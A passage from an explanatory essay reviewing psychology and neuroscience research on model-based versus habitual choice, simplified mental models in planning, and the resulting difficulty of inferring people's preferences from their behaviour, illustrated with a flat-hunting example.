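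The criticism is strongest against the idea of a complete ranking of everything a person might ever care about. Almost nobody has considered most of the possibilities, and different ways of filling the gaps would produce different rankings. The criticism is much weaker against a single momentary preference. If a researcher says that Anna imagined both drinks this morning and found tea more appealing, that is a claim about an event in her head, and it can be wrong even if it is hard to check. According to both the theorem and the critics, no brain recording could settle the separate question of whether that event should count as what she wants.

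Researchers can study the mental process of evaluation, starting with whether people predict outcomes before they choose or merely repeat choices that were rewarded before. Behaviour can still help with this, because an experimenter doesn't need to know a person's whole reward function to design a task in which planning and repetition lead to different choices.

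## Choice experiments: planning or repeating what was rewarded

To tell whether people predict outcomes or repeat whatever was rewarded, experimenters need a situation in which the two strategies lead to different choices. Psychologists mainly use two experiments. In outcome devaluation, they make a reward worthless and see whether people still work for it. In the two-step task, a chance event comes between a choice and its reward, and the experimenters see whether people take that event into account when they choose again.

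### Making a reward worthless

Vivian Valentin, Anthony Dickinson and John O'Doherty adapted the devaluation test from rats to people in *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain* (2007). Volunteers learned that one action tended to bring one food and another action a different food. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes a later experiment of the same kind, which used chocolate milk and tomato juice. Participants chose between two pictures, one of which led to one of these foods half the time and to fruit tea a quarter of the time. The other picture never led to that food.

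Valentin and colleagues next fed the volunteers one of the foods until they would eat no more of it, then let them choose again without delivering either food. According to Dolan and Dayan, the volunteers chose the action for that food less often. They had no new tastes of the food to learn from, so they must have used what it was worth to them at the time. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, was also lower for that action.

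The volunteers had only moderate training. Rats also pass this test at that stage, but with long training pressing the lever becomes a habit. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same change in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos, some for one day and others for three, and then ate their fill of one snack. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

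For years this was the only experiment to have produced habits in people by training them for longer. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to do it again.

| What participants worked for | People | Least training | Most training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
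| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal, over two days |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal, over three days |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 key presses | About 8,600 key presses, over three days |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 key presses | About 11,400 key presses, over three days |

In the shock experiment, a signal on the left or right of a screen warned that a shock was coming to the wrist on that side, and participants could cancel the shock by pressing a foot pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. The share of warnings that participants responded to fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 for the other. People with 33 practice trials adjusted about as well as people with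 two.

The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely. In the version with Fritos, people who had trained for three days slowed by 0.40 presses a second for the snack they had just eaten and sped up by 0.44 for the other one. The one-day group slowed by 0.24 and sped up by 0.42. In a Bayesian comparison, the data were about four times as probable if the length of training made no difference to this pattern than if it did.

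Participants in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes that no longer mattered to them, so habits may have played a part. But more training didn't produce more of these responses. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy adults may form habits and easily override them, in which case the test mainly measures how well people plan. They also point out that Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy scanner, which may have made planning harder, and were told less often that they could stop pressing. Three days may also be too short for habits to form, since new everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form in a diary study they cite, with a range of 18 to 254.

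Researchers have since had some success. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, participants trained on a phone app in their daily lives, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a game that produces inflexible responses in about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude around half of the participants in one version and 30% in another. They haven't yet checked whether these responses resemble real-life habits. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that responding prevented the reward, but this test didn't detect habits either.

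So in short laboratory tasks, people mostly respond to what an outcome is worth to them now. They may do this without imagining the outcome in any detail. Someone who hears that the left electrode is off could follow the rule "ignore the left side" without picturing a shock or its absence. *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior* (Stein, Ruge and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that people do represent the outcome in advance. The researchers scanned 59 people and found that activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex carried information about which outcome was coming. In some of that region, the information was stronger in people who adjusted more to devaluation. The researchers describe the result as preliminary.

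### The two-step task

A devaluation test involves a single change in an outcome's value. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the value of the outcomes changes continually, so every trial is a small test of planning.

Each trial begins with two symbols, A and B. The participant picks one and then sees a pair of new symbols, either the pink pair or the blue pair. Symbol A leads to the pink pair 70% of the time and to the blue pair 30% of the time. Symbol B has the reverse odds, and these odds never change. The participant then picks one symbol from the pair and either wins a coin or gets nothing. Each of the four second-stage symbols has its own chance of paying out, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning which one is best.

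Suppose a participant thinks that the best pink symbol pays out 80% of the time and the best blue one 40% of the time. If a coin is worth 1, a planner can work out the value of each first choice from the 70/30 odds:

V(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

V(B) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

Symbol A is better by 0.16. A model-free learner stores a value for each symbol instead of doing this arithmetic. When a coin follows its choice, it raises the value of the symbol it picked.

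Most of the time the two strategies agree. Suppose the participant picks A, gets the pink pair and wins a coin. A model-free learner now values A more, while a planner values the pink pair more. Because A usually leads to the pink pair, both have more reason to pick A again.

They disagree when a reward follows a rare transition. Suppose the participant picks A, gets the blue pair against the odds, and wins a coin with the best blue symbol. The model-free learner again raises the stored value of A, since it picked A and a coin followed. The planner raises its estimate of the blue symbol, and the best way to get back to blue is to pick B. If the participant moves each estimate halfway towards the latest result, the blue symbol goes from 0.4 to 0.7. The planner's new values are

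V(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.77

V(B) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.73

The values of both first choices have risen, B's by 0.21 and A's by only 0.09. The planner still slightly prefers A but is much more likely to try B than before.

The table shows how much higher A's value is than B's under each strategy, assuming the model-free learner starts with a stored value of 0.6 for both symbols and moves the stored value halfway towards each result. The last row is a weighted average, with 39% of the weight on planning.

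| Strategy | Before the trial | After a coin from pink (common) | After a coin from blue (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Model-free | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mixture | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

A coin makes the mixed participant more likely to repeat A after either a common or a rare transition, as it does for the model-free learner. The increase is smaller after a rare transition, which is evidence of planning. Failures have the opposite effect. If the blue symbol pays nothing after a rare transition, its value falls to 0.2 and the planner's preference for A grows to 0.24, while the model-free learner halves its value for A.

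### What people did

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults, who each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner after 50 practice trials. The experimenters told them that each first symbol usually led to one particular pair and that these odds were fixed, but did not say which pair. The participants had two seconds to make each choice and received 20p for every coin.

The participants showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a coin, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. They also tended to repeat their previous choice whatever had happened, which neither strategy predicts. Individuals differed a good deal. The estimated effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 participants, and its dependence on the transition, which indicates planning, was clear in 10.

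The researchers then fitted a model in which each person mixes the two kinds of value:

V(mixed) = w × V(model-based) + (1 − w) × V(model-free)

The median weight on planning, w, was 0.39, with the remaining 0.61 on the model-free values. The middle half of the participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. A mixture of the two strategies fitted the choices better than either alone.

The brain recordings were more surprising, because they showed signs of planning in the ventral striatum. Neuroscientists had long linked this region deep in the brain with model-free learning, because its activity follows reward prediction errors. If it belonged to a separate model-free system, its activity should not have reflected the 70/30 odds, even in people who were planning. Instead, partly model-based predictions fitted the signal best, and the model-based part was larger in people whose choices showed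 more planning. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning may help to train habits, so that a person can later repeat the planned choices without working them out again. They cautioned that a scanner measures blood flow, and that the model-based part of the signal may not come from dopamine, the chemical usually associated with prediction errors.

If they are right, a stored value can contain the results of earlier planning. Someone who once chose a route to work carefully and has driven it without thinking ever since is acting from habit, but the habit reflects a judgement about outcomes. An observer who dismissed everything model-free as irrelevant to the person's values would miss that judgement.

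### Other explanations of the same choices

The 39% and 61% are weights in a model that allows only two strategies. Researchers have since found several other strategies that produce similar choices, and these don't all bias the weights in the same direction.

In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out that a habit can look like planning in this kind of task, because a model-free learner could do well if it remembered a little of what had just happened. Suppose B tends to pay off after a coin from the blue pair, and A after a coin from the pink pair. Over many trials, someone could learn one value for "B, when blue has just paid" and another for "A, when pink has just paid". After a rare transition to blue and a coin, they would pick B, as a planner would, but without predicting anything. Learning such values takes a lot of practice, so the worry is greatest for animals that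 perform thousands of trials and less pressing for people who have heard the rules and play for an hour. Still, the pattern of choices alone can't establish that anyone looked ahead.

Planning can also look like habit. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine argued that people plan whole sequences of actions and then carry them out without deciding on each step, as when tying their shoes. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) explain how this could mislead researchers. Suppose a participant decides in advance on "A, then the left-hand symbol". A rare transition takes them to the blue pair, but they pay no attention to it, choose the left-hand symbol as planned, and win a coin. On the next trial they remember only that this sequence led to a coin, so they plan to repeat it. They appear to be model-free because they pick A again, although they chose the sequence for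 its predicted outcome.

Morris and Cushman realised that this depends on the prize. In the original task every win ends on the same screen, so a person acting out of habit can think of the outcome as "money". They replaced the coin with points from −5 to 5. With so many possible prizes, it is more natural to think of the outcome as the symbol one ended up choosing, whose worth changes over time. Someone who plans sequences then has to consider how likely each sequence is to lead back to that symbol, and no longer looks model-free after a rare transition. In two experiments, people still showed the model-free pattern, along with clear signs of planning in sequences, so Morris and Cushman concluded that people do both.

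Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that participants might also be planning with the wrong model. For example, a participant might suspect that choosing one of the first symbols lowers the chance of a coin, whatever comes next. It would then make sense to avoid that symbol after a loss, even when the transition was rare. The participant is predicting outcomes, but the standard analysis counts the choice as model-free because it assumes that every planner uses the experimenter's model of the task. When Feher da Silva and Hare gave participants fuller instructions, with a story that explained why the transitions happened, the participants' choices became almost entirely model-based.

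In a 2023 follow-up, Feher da Silva, Hare and colleagues argued that flaws in earlier analyses of the ventral striatum had probably produced the mixed signal. Using what they considered better methods, they found no evidence of model-free prediction errors there. They also found that instructions which led to more correct planning made the task less effortful, which challenges the common view that people fall back on habit to save effort. Liu, Rabovsky and Schad (2023), in *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making*, cite opposing evidence from studies in which people planned less while doing a second task. In their own small sample, people whose minds wandered more also planned less. Both sets of findings could be true if planning requires attention, but less of it when people understand the task well.

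These criticisms matter for anyone trying to infer preferences. If Feher da Silva and Hare are right, many choices that look habitual express a judgement about predicted outcomes, and the mistake is in the person's beliefs. An observer would have to know what the participant believed about the task to recognise this, as with the man who eats poisoned cheese because he thinks it is fresh. Morris and Cushman's results make it unlikely that wrong beliefs explain all of these choices, but the 61% can't be taken as the share of people's choices that come from habit.

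### Between planning and habit

Some strategies really do lie in between. The best known is the successor representation, in which a person stores how often one situation leads to each later situation, and keeps this separate from what those situations are worth. The value of a situation s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is how often the person expects to visit s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there. A planner would work out M afresh by following each possible path step by step. With a successor representation, the person remembers M from experience and only has to multiply and add.

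The difference shows when something changes. Suppose a traveller has learned that the red train leads, after a change at a junction, to a beach worth 10, and that the blue train leads through another junction to a car park worth 1. If a storm ruins the beach, they can set its reward to 0 and will immediately value the red train less. Suppose instead that they discover, while at the junctions, that the two onward lines have swapped destinations. A planner would combine this with their knowledge of which junction each train goes to, and choose the blue train. But the traveller's stored M still links the red train to the beach, so they will keep choosing it until they have ridden the whole route again.

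In a 2017 experiment with this structure, Ida Momennejad and colleagues had people learn two sequences of situations that ended in different rewards. The experimenters then changed either the rewards or the connections between situations, let people experience only the later parts of the sequences, and asked which starting point they now preferred. Participants changed their preferences more readily when the rewards had changed than when the connections had. A pure planner would adjust equally well to both changes, and a simple model-free learner would adjust to neither. Because participants partly adjusted to new connections, the researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with some planning.

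Outcome devaluation can't detect this strategy. Feeding someone M&Ms until they are full changes the reward but not the connections, so a person who relies on a successor representation would pass the test. That may not matter much for finding out what people value, because such a person still judges outcomes by their current worth, though they may misjudge where an action leads.

### How much one person's score reveals

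Many researchers measure each person's weight on planning and compare it with age, intelligence or psychiatric symptoms. A weakness of the original task for this purpose is that planning barely increases participants' rewards. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, planning increases rewards more in later versions.

This is because the gap between the two first choices is always 0.4 times the gap between the best pink symbol and the best blue one (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). The payout rates stay between 25% and 75%, so the gap is at most 0.5 at the second stage and 0.2 at the first. With 20p coins, the better first choice is worth at most 4p more per trial. Participants also see the result of only one of the four symbols each time, so their estimates are often out of date. The 33 participants tested by Liu and colleagues picked the better first symbol 50.2%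 of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. But their responses to rewards and transitions showed that they were using both strategies.

An observer who saw only those first choices, and assumed that people pick better options more often than worse ones, would conclude that the participants didn't care about money.

Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, checked whether planning scores are stable, using data from 554 young people who had done the task twice, about a year and a half apart. The usual scores, based on choices alone, were unstable. They became much more stable when the researchers used more trials and added reaction times. A person who expects the pink pair tends to respond quickly when it appears and more slowly when the blue pair appears instead, so the delay is a second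 sign that they were looking ahead.

Averages over large groups are more reliable. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets totaling 4,990 people. In every dataset, people with more compulsive symptoms and intrusive thoughts planned less. But the effect was tiny, accounting for roughly 1.4% of the differences between people that age, gender and education or IQ did not explain.

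Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, analyzed two-step data without assuming any particular strategy. They counted how often each person made every possible short sequence of choices, tested which sequences were associated with a given trait, and corrected for the large number of comparisons. One sequence was more common in people with more compulsive symptoms, with a correlation of 0.12, again about 1.4% of the variation. They warn that a model can fit better than all its rivals and still misdescribe what people are doing. The history of the two-step task supports this warning. The mixture model fit better than simpler versions of itself in the original comparison, which included no model of planners with mistaken beliefs.

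The two main tests, the two-step task and devaluation, agree only in part about who plans. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which people with higher planning scores on the two-step task also adjusted better to devaluation. Model-free scores in these studies were unrelated to who kept working for a worthless outcome, although they should have been related if the scores measure habit. In the phone app study, people with higher model-free scores were *more* likely to adjust to devaluation, and planning scores made no difference. The planning score therefore has some support as a measure of looking ahead, but the model-free score probably doesn't measure habit in the ordinary sense.

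### Do planners wait longer for rewards?

If people judge future rewards by imagining them, those who plan more might also be more patient. Economists measure patience by how steeply a person discounts delayed rewards. In a common formula, an amount A after a delay of D days is worth

V = A / (1 + k × D)

where a higher k means less patience. If k is 0.01, £15 in 30 days is worth £11.54, and the person will wait for it instead of taking £10 now. If k is 0.02, it is worth £9.38 and they will take the £10.

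Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017), in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*, had good reasons to expect that people who plan more would discount future rewards less. In several earlier experiments, people discounted less when prompted to think about the future, and people with addictions tend both to plan less and to discount more. But L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, had increased both planning and discounting.

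Solway and colleagues gave 168 people the two-step task and a set of hypothetical choices between money now and more money later. They analysed the results in 24 ways, varying the model of each task and the group of participants, and found no relationship between planning and patience in any of them.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Some participants did the two tasks nearly two years apart. Solway and colleagues defended this by noting that discounting stays stable for at least a year, but nobody had then tested whether planning scores do, and Shahar and colleagues later found that they don't. Unstable scores make real correlations look weaker. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3, and the reliability of the two measures were 0.3 for planning and 0.8 for discounting (invented figures). A simple comparison would then be expected to find a correlation of 0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about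 0.15, which a study of 168 people would miss about half the time. Solway and colleagues also found no relationship among the 51 participants who did both tasks on the same day, but that group was small.

There may be no relationship. Solway and colleagues point out that a person who vividly imagines the future may find it bleak or uncertain, which makes it sensible to take the money now. Prompting people to imagine the future may also make them do something they don't normally do when they choose. If so, a one-step hypothetical that asks someone to picture next month could make them more patient than they would otherwise be, and their answer would partly be an effect of the question.

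### The experimenter supplies the reward

All of the two-step analyses assume that participants want coins. The researchers assign a coin a value of 1 and an empty result a value of 0, then estimate how people pursue coins. In the terms used for the tea drinker, they fix the reward function and infer the planner. This assumption is reasonable when the prize is money, and it is why the experiment works. But the results can't reveal what participants want, because the researchers assumed it from the start.

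The tea drinker's ambiguity also remains in these experiments. A participant who disliked coins and tended to choose the option they expected to be worse would make the same choices as someone who liked coins, and would get the same planning score. Researchers rule out the first kind of participant only by assuming that people want money.

More ordinary motives are harder to rule out. A participant might try the blue pair out of curiosity, or repeat a symbol because they like its shape. In the model, these choices can only count as noise, a tendency to repeat, or a response to coins.

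Outcome devaluation comes closer to people's own preferences, because it changes how much the participant values a reward and not just how often the reward comes. But researchers have to check that the value has changed. In the snack experiments, de Wit and colleagues asked participants how much they wanted each food before and after the meal, and confirmed that they wanted one of the foods less afterward. Without those ratings, continued pressing would be hard to interpret, because the key presses would be the same whether a participant was acting from habit, still wanted a few more M&Ms, or was following the instruction to earn as much as possible. The participants' answers about what they wanted at that moment allowed the experimenters to call the pressing a failure to adjust.

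## Planning experiments: what people include in a mental model

A person can choose by predicting outcomes and still leave most of the situation out of the prediction. Suppose Maya is choosing between two flats. She compares their rent and size, decides the first is better, and never thinks about noise. Her evaluation is model-based, but her mental model contains only two features. What the evaluation reveals about her preferences depends partly on why noise is missing.

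Nobody could list everything Maya might have thought about, so psychologists use mazes and games to study how people simplify a situation. In these tasks, they know every feature and can check which ones a person took in.

### A maze with seven obstacles

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 161 people who each moved a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Every maze had a cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles. Some obstacles blocked a tempting route, while others made no difference to the best route. Participants could see the whole maze, so they only had to decide which parts to take into account. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked participants to rate how aware they had been of each one on an eight-point scale.

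To predict the answers, the researchers worked out which obstacles an ideal planner with limited attention would include. They call a simplified model a construal, and score each possible construal c by its value of representation:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who believes that the maze contains only the obstacles in c. U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the *real* maze, where every move subtracts 1 from the construal's value. C(c) is the number of obstacles in the construal, so each one also subtracts 1.

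Suppose obstacle X blocks the obvious route, obstacle Y sits in a corner, and someone who overlooks X wastes three moves bumping into it.

| Obstacles in the model | Moves in the real maze | Cost of representing them | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Y only | 15 | 1 | −16 |
| X only | 12 | 1 | −13 |
| X and Y | 12 | 2 | −14 |

The best model contains X and omits Y, because adding Y would make the model more accurate without improving the plan. Ho and colleagues assume that people choose better models more often, and in their main predictions a model that scores one point higher is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The ideal planner would therefore almost always notice X and ignore Y.

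People's answers broadly followed these predictions. Awareness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation (a typical difference between obstacles) in the predicted probability that people would include an obstacle. The pattern also appeared when the obstacles vanished at the first move, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path was a better predictor of memory than the formula, so people might simply have remembered whatever was near their path. When the researchers combined all the explanations and then removed one at a time, the fit worsened by 1,080 points without distance and by 499 without the formula. They therefore designed four new mazes in which some obstacles affected the best route but lay far from it. This time they showed people two possible positions for an obstacle and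 asked which was the real one. Removing the formula worsened the fit for correct answers by 112 points, while removing the best rival explanation worsened it by only 6.

Other volunteers did not have to plan. One group saw the same mazes for the same length of time while watching for a red dot, and another followed a trail of markers along somebody else's route. What these groups remembered partly predicted what the planners remembered, but adding the formula improved the predictions. So planning itself seems to affect which obstacles people take in.

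### Building the model along the way

The formula specifies what makes a construal good, but not how people find one. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and Ho and colleagues' program scored each of them against the full maze. Doing the same would take a person much more effort than including every obstacle.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that requires less computation. A person starts with a nearly empty mental model of a maze and imagines a route through it. After each imagined step, they look a little way ahead, and if the route is about to hit an obstacle, they add it to the model and continue. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while may drop out of memory.

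The two accounts make almost the same predictions about what people remember. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the memory test from the redesigned mazes and found a correlation of 0.95 with the predictions of their just-in-time account and 0.93 with those of the earlier account. The difference was larger in experiments where obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 for the just-in-time account and 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier one. The hidden mazes may favour the just-in-time account, because people can't tell whether an obstacle matters before uncovering it.

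If Chen and colleagues are right, what people include in a mental model depends on what they think about first. Suppose two routes through a maze look equally good, but an obstacle blocks one of them near the end. Someone who imagines the open route first may never represent the obstacle, while someone who starts with the blocked route will. Their models differ even though they want the same thing and see the same maze. Maya might likewise have thought about noise if she had begun by picturing the bedroom.

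### Stopping at a large loss

People can also leave out a whole stretch of the future when they plan. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan between two and eight moves around six boxes. At each box, volunteers pressed one of two keys to move to one of two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to go through in a few seconds. The researchers suspected that people prune, meaning they stop considering a sequence once it runs into a large loss.

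The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. In the group that risked losing 140, pruning was harmless because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the large loss. In the other groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the loss to a bigger gain, so pruning cost people money, but they still pruned about as much as the group that risked 140. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People could accept a large loss in a short sequence, but often missed the same opportunity when it came later in a long one.

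The volunteers kept pruning even when it left them worse off, so Huys and colleagues regard pruning as a Pavlovian response, a mental withdrawal from something aversive. Pavlovian evaluation can therefore affect a model-based judgement before the person has finished predicting the outcome.

An observer could easily mistake pruning for a strong dislike of losses. Suppose a sequence loses 100 and then gains 140. Someone who looks all the way ahead values it at 40, but someone who stops at the loss values it at −100. An observer who assumes that everyone looks all the way ahead can explain the second valuation only if the loss feels like −240, since −240 + 140 = −100. When Huys and colleagues tested this alternative, their volunteers did seem to weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this couldn't explain the volunteers' choices without pruning.

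If Maya turned down a flat because of a huge deposit, she might really hate paying deposits, or she might have pruned the option, stopping at the deposit without imagining living in the flat. Her mood may affect which of these happened, since among the healthy volunteers, those with more symptoms of low mood were more likely to prune.

### Which outcomes people inspect

A person's choices are only weak evidence of how they planned. In the Mouselab-MDP task, participants guide a spider across a web in three moves. Each point on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10, which participants can reveal by clicking on it and waiting three seconds. One version has only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion orders in which to inspect the points. The clicks show which outcomes a participant looked at before moving.

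People inspected outcomes selectively but sensibly. In the first experiment, 81.5% of clicks continued a path that looked at least as good as any other, compared with 51.7% for a program that clicked at random. Participants earned on average only 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks. When the experimenters put the largest gains and losses at the ends of the paths, people tended to look there first. When the order made little difference, they had a habit of working forwards from the start.

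Clicking may change how people plan, and a click shows only that they looked at an outcome. Researchers can also use eye movements. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, for example, estimates how far ahead people plan by comparing where they look before setting off with the shortest routes through their next one, two, three or four goals. As with clicks, people may look at a feature without giving it any weight.

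People also seem to think longer when thinking would help more, as *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* concludes. So when people leave something out, they have often judged, perhaps without noticing, that it was unlikely to affect the decision, though that judgement can be wrong.

### What practice changes

Beginners overlook things they would care about if they saw them. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted players' moves with a program that searches possible continuations, drops unpromising ones, and sometimes misses a pattern on the board. The program predicted people's moves less well when it never missed patterns.

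Thirty people then played five sessions against a computer. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to planning further ahead and 46 to overlooking less. The players did not get better at judging positions. With practice, 1,000 users of a phone app also planned further ahead and overlooked less, but unlike the first group, they got better at judging positions too.

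The best-fitting programs planned four to six moves ahead, which is more than players tended to report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the later moves in these plans are vague, and that the program often keeps searching after it has settled on a move. The estimates are probably better for comparing players than for counting the moves they actually imagined. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts an expert who searches about five moves deep with an "Intuitive Gamer" who looks less far ahead, and favours the second as an account of people facing an unfamiliar game.

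More time to think doesn't necessarily produce a more complete model. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave players up to 20 seconds per move instead of 5, the players' estimated planning depth increased, but so did their estimated lapses, and they played no better.

Most people choose a flat only a few times, so Maya may be closer to a beginner than an expert. If she had once lived above a bar, she would probably think of noise when choosing her next flat. Her preferences needn't have changed, because experience may only have taught her to include noise, which she already cared about, in her mental model.

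### Options that come to mind

Maya compared two flats. She could also have considered a third, a houseboat, or staying where she was, but people can only choose from the options that come to mind.

*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that people thinking of options don't list everything they could do, such as standing on their head or buying seven cans of tomatoes. The options that occur to them already come with some evaluation, perhaps from past rewards or from bodily feelings associated with similar situations. The article also distinguishes how pleasant an option feels from how useful it is for a goal. Yoga, for example, may be relaxing in itself and also good for someone's health.

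This is a proposal about how people generate options, not an experimental result. If past rewards do help bring options to mind, a person may carefully predict the outcomes of options that model-free evaluation has already shortlisted. Maya might look only in neighbourhoods where she has been happy. An observer who saw her ignore the rest of the city could not conclude that she had compared the other areas and liked them less.

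### Preference, mistake or both?

Suppose that on rent and size alone, Maya would give the first flat 60 points and the second 55. Ordinary street noise would take between 0 and 4 points off either flat. Even with the worst street noise at the first flat and none at the second, the first would still score higher, 56 to 55. But if the first flat is above a nightclub, the noise lowers its score by 20 points, to 40. Maya would then prefer the second flat if she included noise in her model.

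She really does prefer the first flat on rent and size, even if the nightclub is there. Her mistake, in that case, is to infer that the flat is also better to live in. Her preference for the first flat as a whole holds only while noise stays within its usual range. In Armstrong's partial preferences, noise would be a background variable. But unlike the distance to Voyager 2, noise quite often leaves its usual range when people look for flats in a city.

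The closer the two flats' scores, the smaller the change in noise needed to reverse Maya's preference. If the second flat had scored only 35, she would prefer the first even with the nightclub underneath. Someone acting on her preference would therefore need to know roughly how strong it was, as well as which flat she ranked higher.

Leaving noise out may also have been reasonable, even if the result is bad. Suppose that one flat in fifty is above something like a nightclub, that thinking about noise would lead Maya to check, and that the second flat is quiet. Switching to it would gain her 15 points, so the expected benefit of thinking about noise is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points. If including another feature takes 1 point of effort, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, thinking about noise isn't worth the effort. On a street full of bars, where the chance might be one in five, the expected benefit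 is 3 points, so leaving noise out would be an oversight, even though she might make the same choice for the same conscious reasons.

### Not caring or not noticing

Suppose an observer sees Maya sign the lease for the flat above the nightclub. She may not mind noise, she may have reasonably assumed that the flat was about as quiet as most, or she may have forgotten about noise despite the queue outside. The choice is the same in all three cases, but an assistant looking for her next flat should treat noise as unimportant to her only in the first.

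*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when an observer assumes that people notice everything. The researchers simulated a driver on a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice that make the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The driver tended to leave ice out of its model and so drove over it. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver knows about the ice. They gave the program the true rewards for everything else and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, which amounts to supposing that the driver likes ice.

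The bonus didn't reproduce the driving well, even when the program could also adjust how error-prone and how impatient the driver was. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted version largely avoided the second one and sometimes failed to reach its goal. An observer might realize from the poor fit here that the explanation is wrong. But Banerjee and colleagues chose the scenario to show that the method *can* fail in this way, and in simpler situations a wrongly inferred liking for ice might fit the behavior well.

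Their alternative is to infer what the driver tends to ignore. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered the tendencies to notice or ignore ice and cones fairly accurately, but did less well with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers usually take parked cars into account whatever their tendency, so their behaviour provides little evidence of that tendency.

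The method requires the driver's rewards as an input, and it considers only features that the researchers list. They haven't yet tested it on human drivers. In value learning, however, the observer is trying to find out the rewards. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring rewards and attention together, but then either indifference to ice or failure to notice it could explain the same driving.

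The maze experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenters set the goal. They can classify an obstacle as irrelevant if leaving it out of the plan doesn't lengthen the route, and as an oversight if someone misses it and it does matter. Sorting the features of a flat this way requires already knowing what Maya cares about. A memory test wouldn't help, because she could truthfully say she had been "not at all" aware of noise whether she sleeps through anything or forgot to think about it.

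The obvious remedy is to tell Maya about the nightclub and see whether she changes her mind. If she still prefers the first flat, either she doesn't mind the noise or the flat's other advantages outweigh it, and a second comparison between flats that differ only in noise could show which. If she switches, noise matters to her, but we still wouldn't know whether she had forgotten about it or had sensibly assumed the street was quiet. An assistant would need to know this to predict her next unaided choice, but might not need to know it just to find her a good flat. Asking about noise could also make it seem more important to her than it would after she had lived there for a month.

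## Brain recordings while people imagine outcomes

Maya's lease doesn't show whether she thought about noise, and she may not remember. A recording of her brain activity as she chose might show what she imagined, but not necessarily whether she liked it.

Most researchers use one of two methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there, peaking about five seconds later. A scanner typically takes a picture of the whole brain every second or two and divides it into blocks a few millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields that electrical currents in neurons produce around the head. It can follow changes from one millisecond to the next, but it is worse than fMRI at showing where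 they happen, especially deep in the brain.

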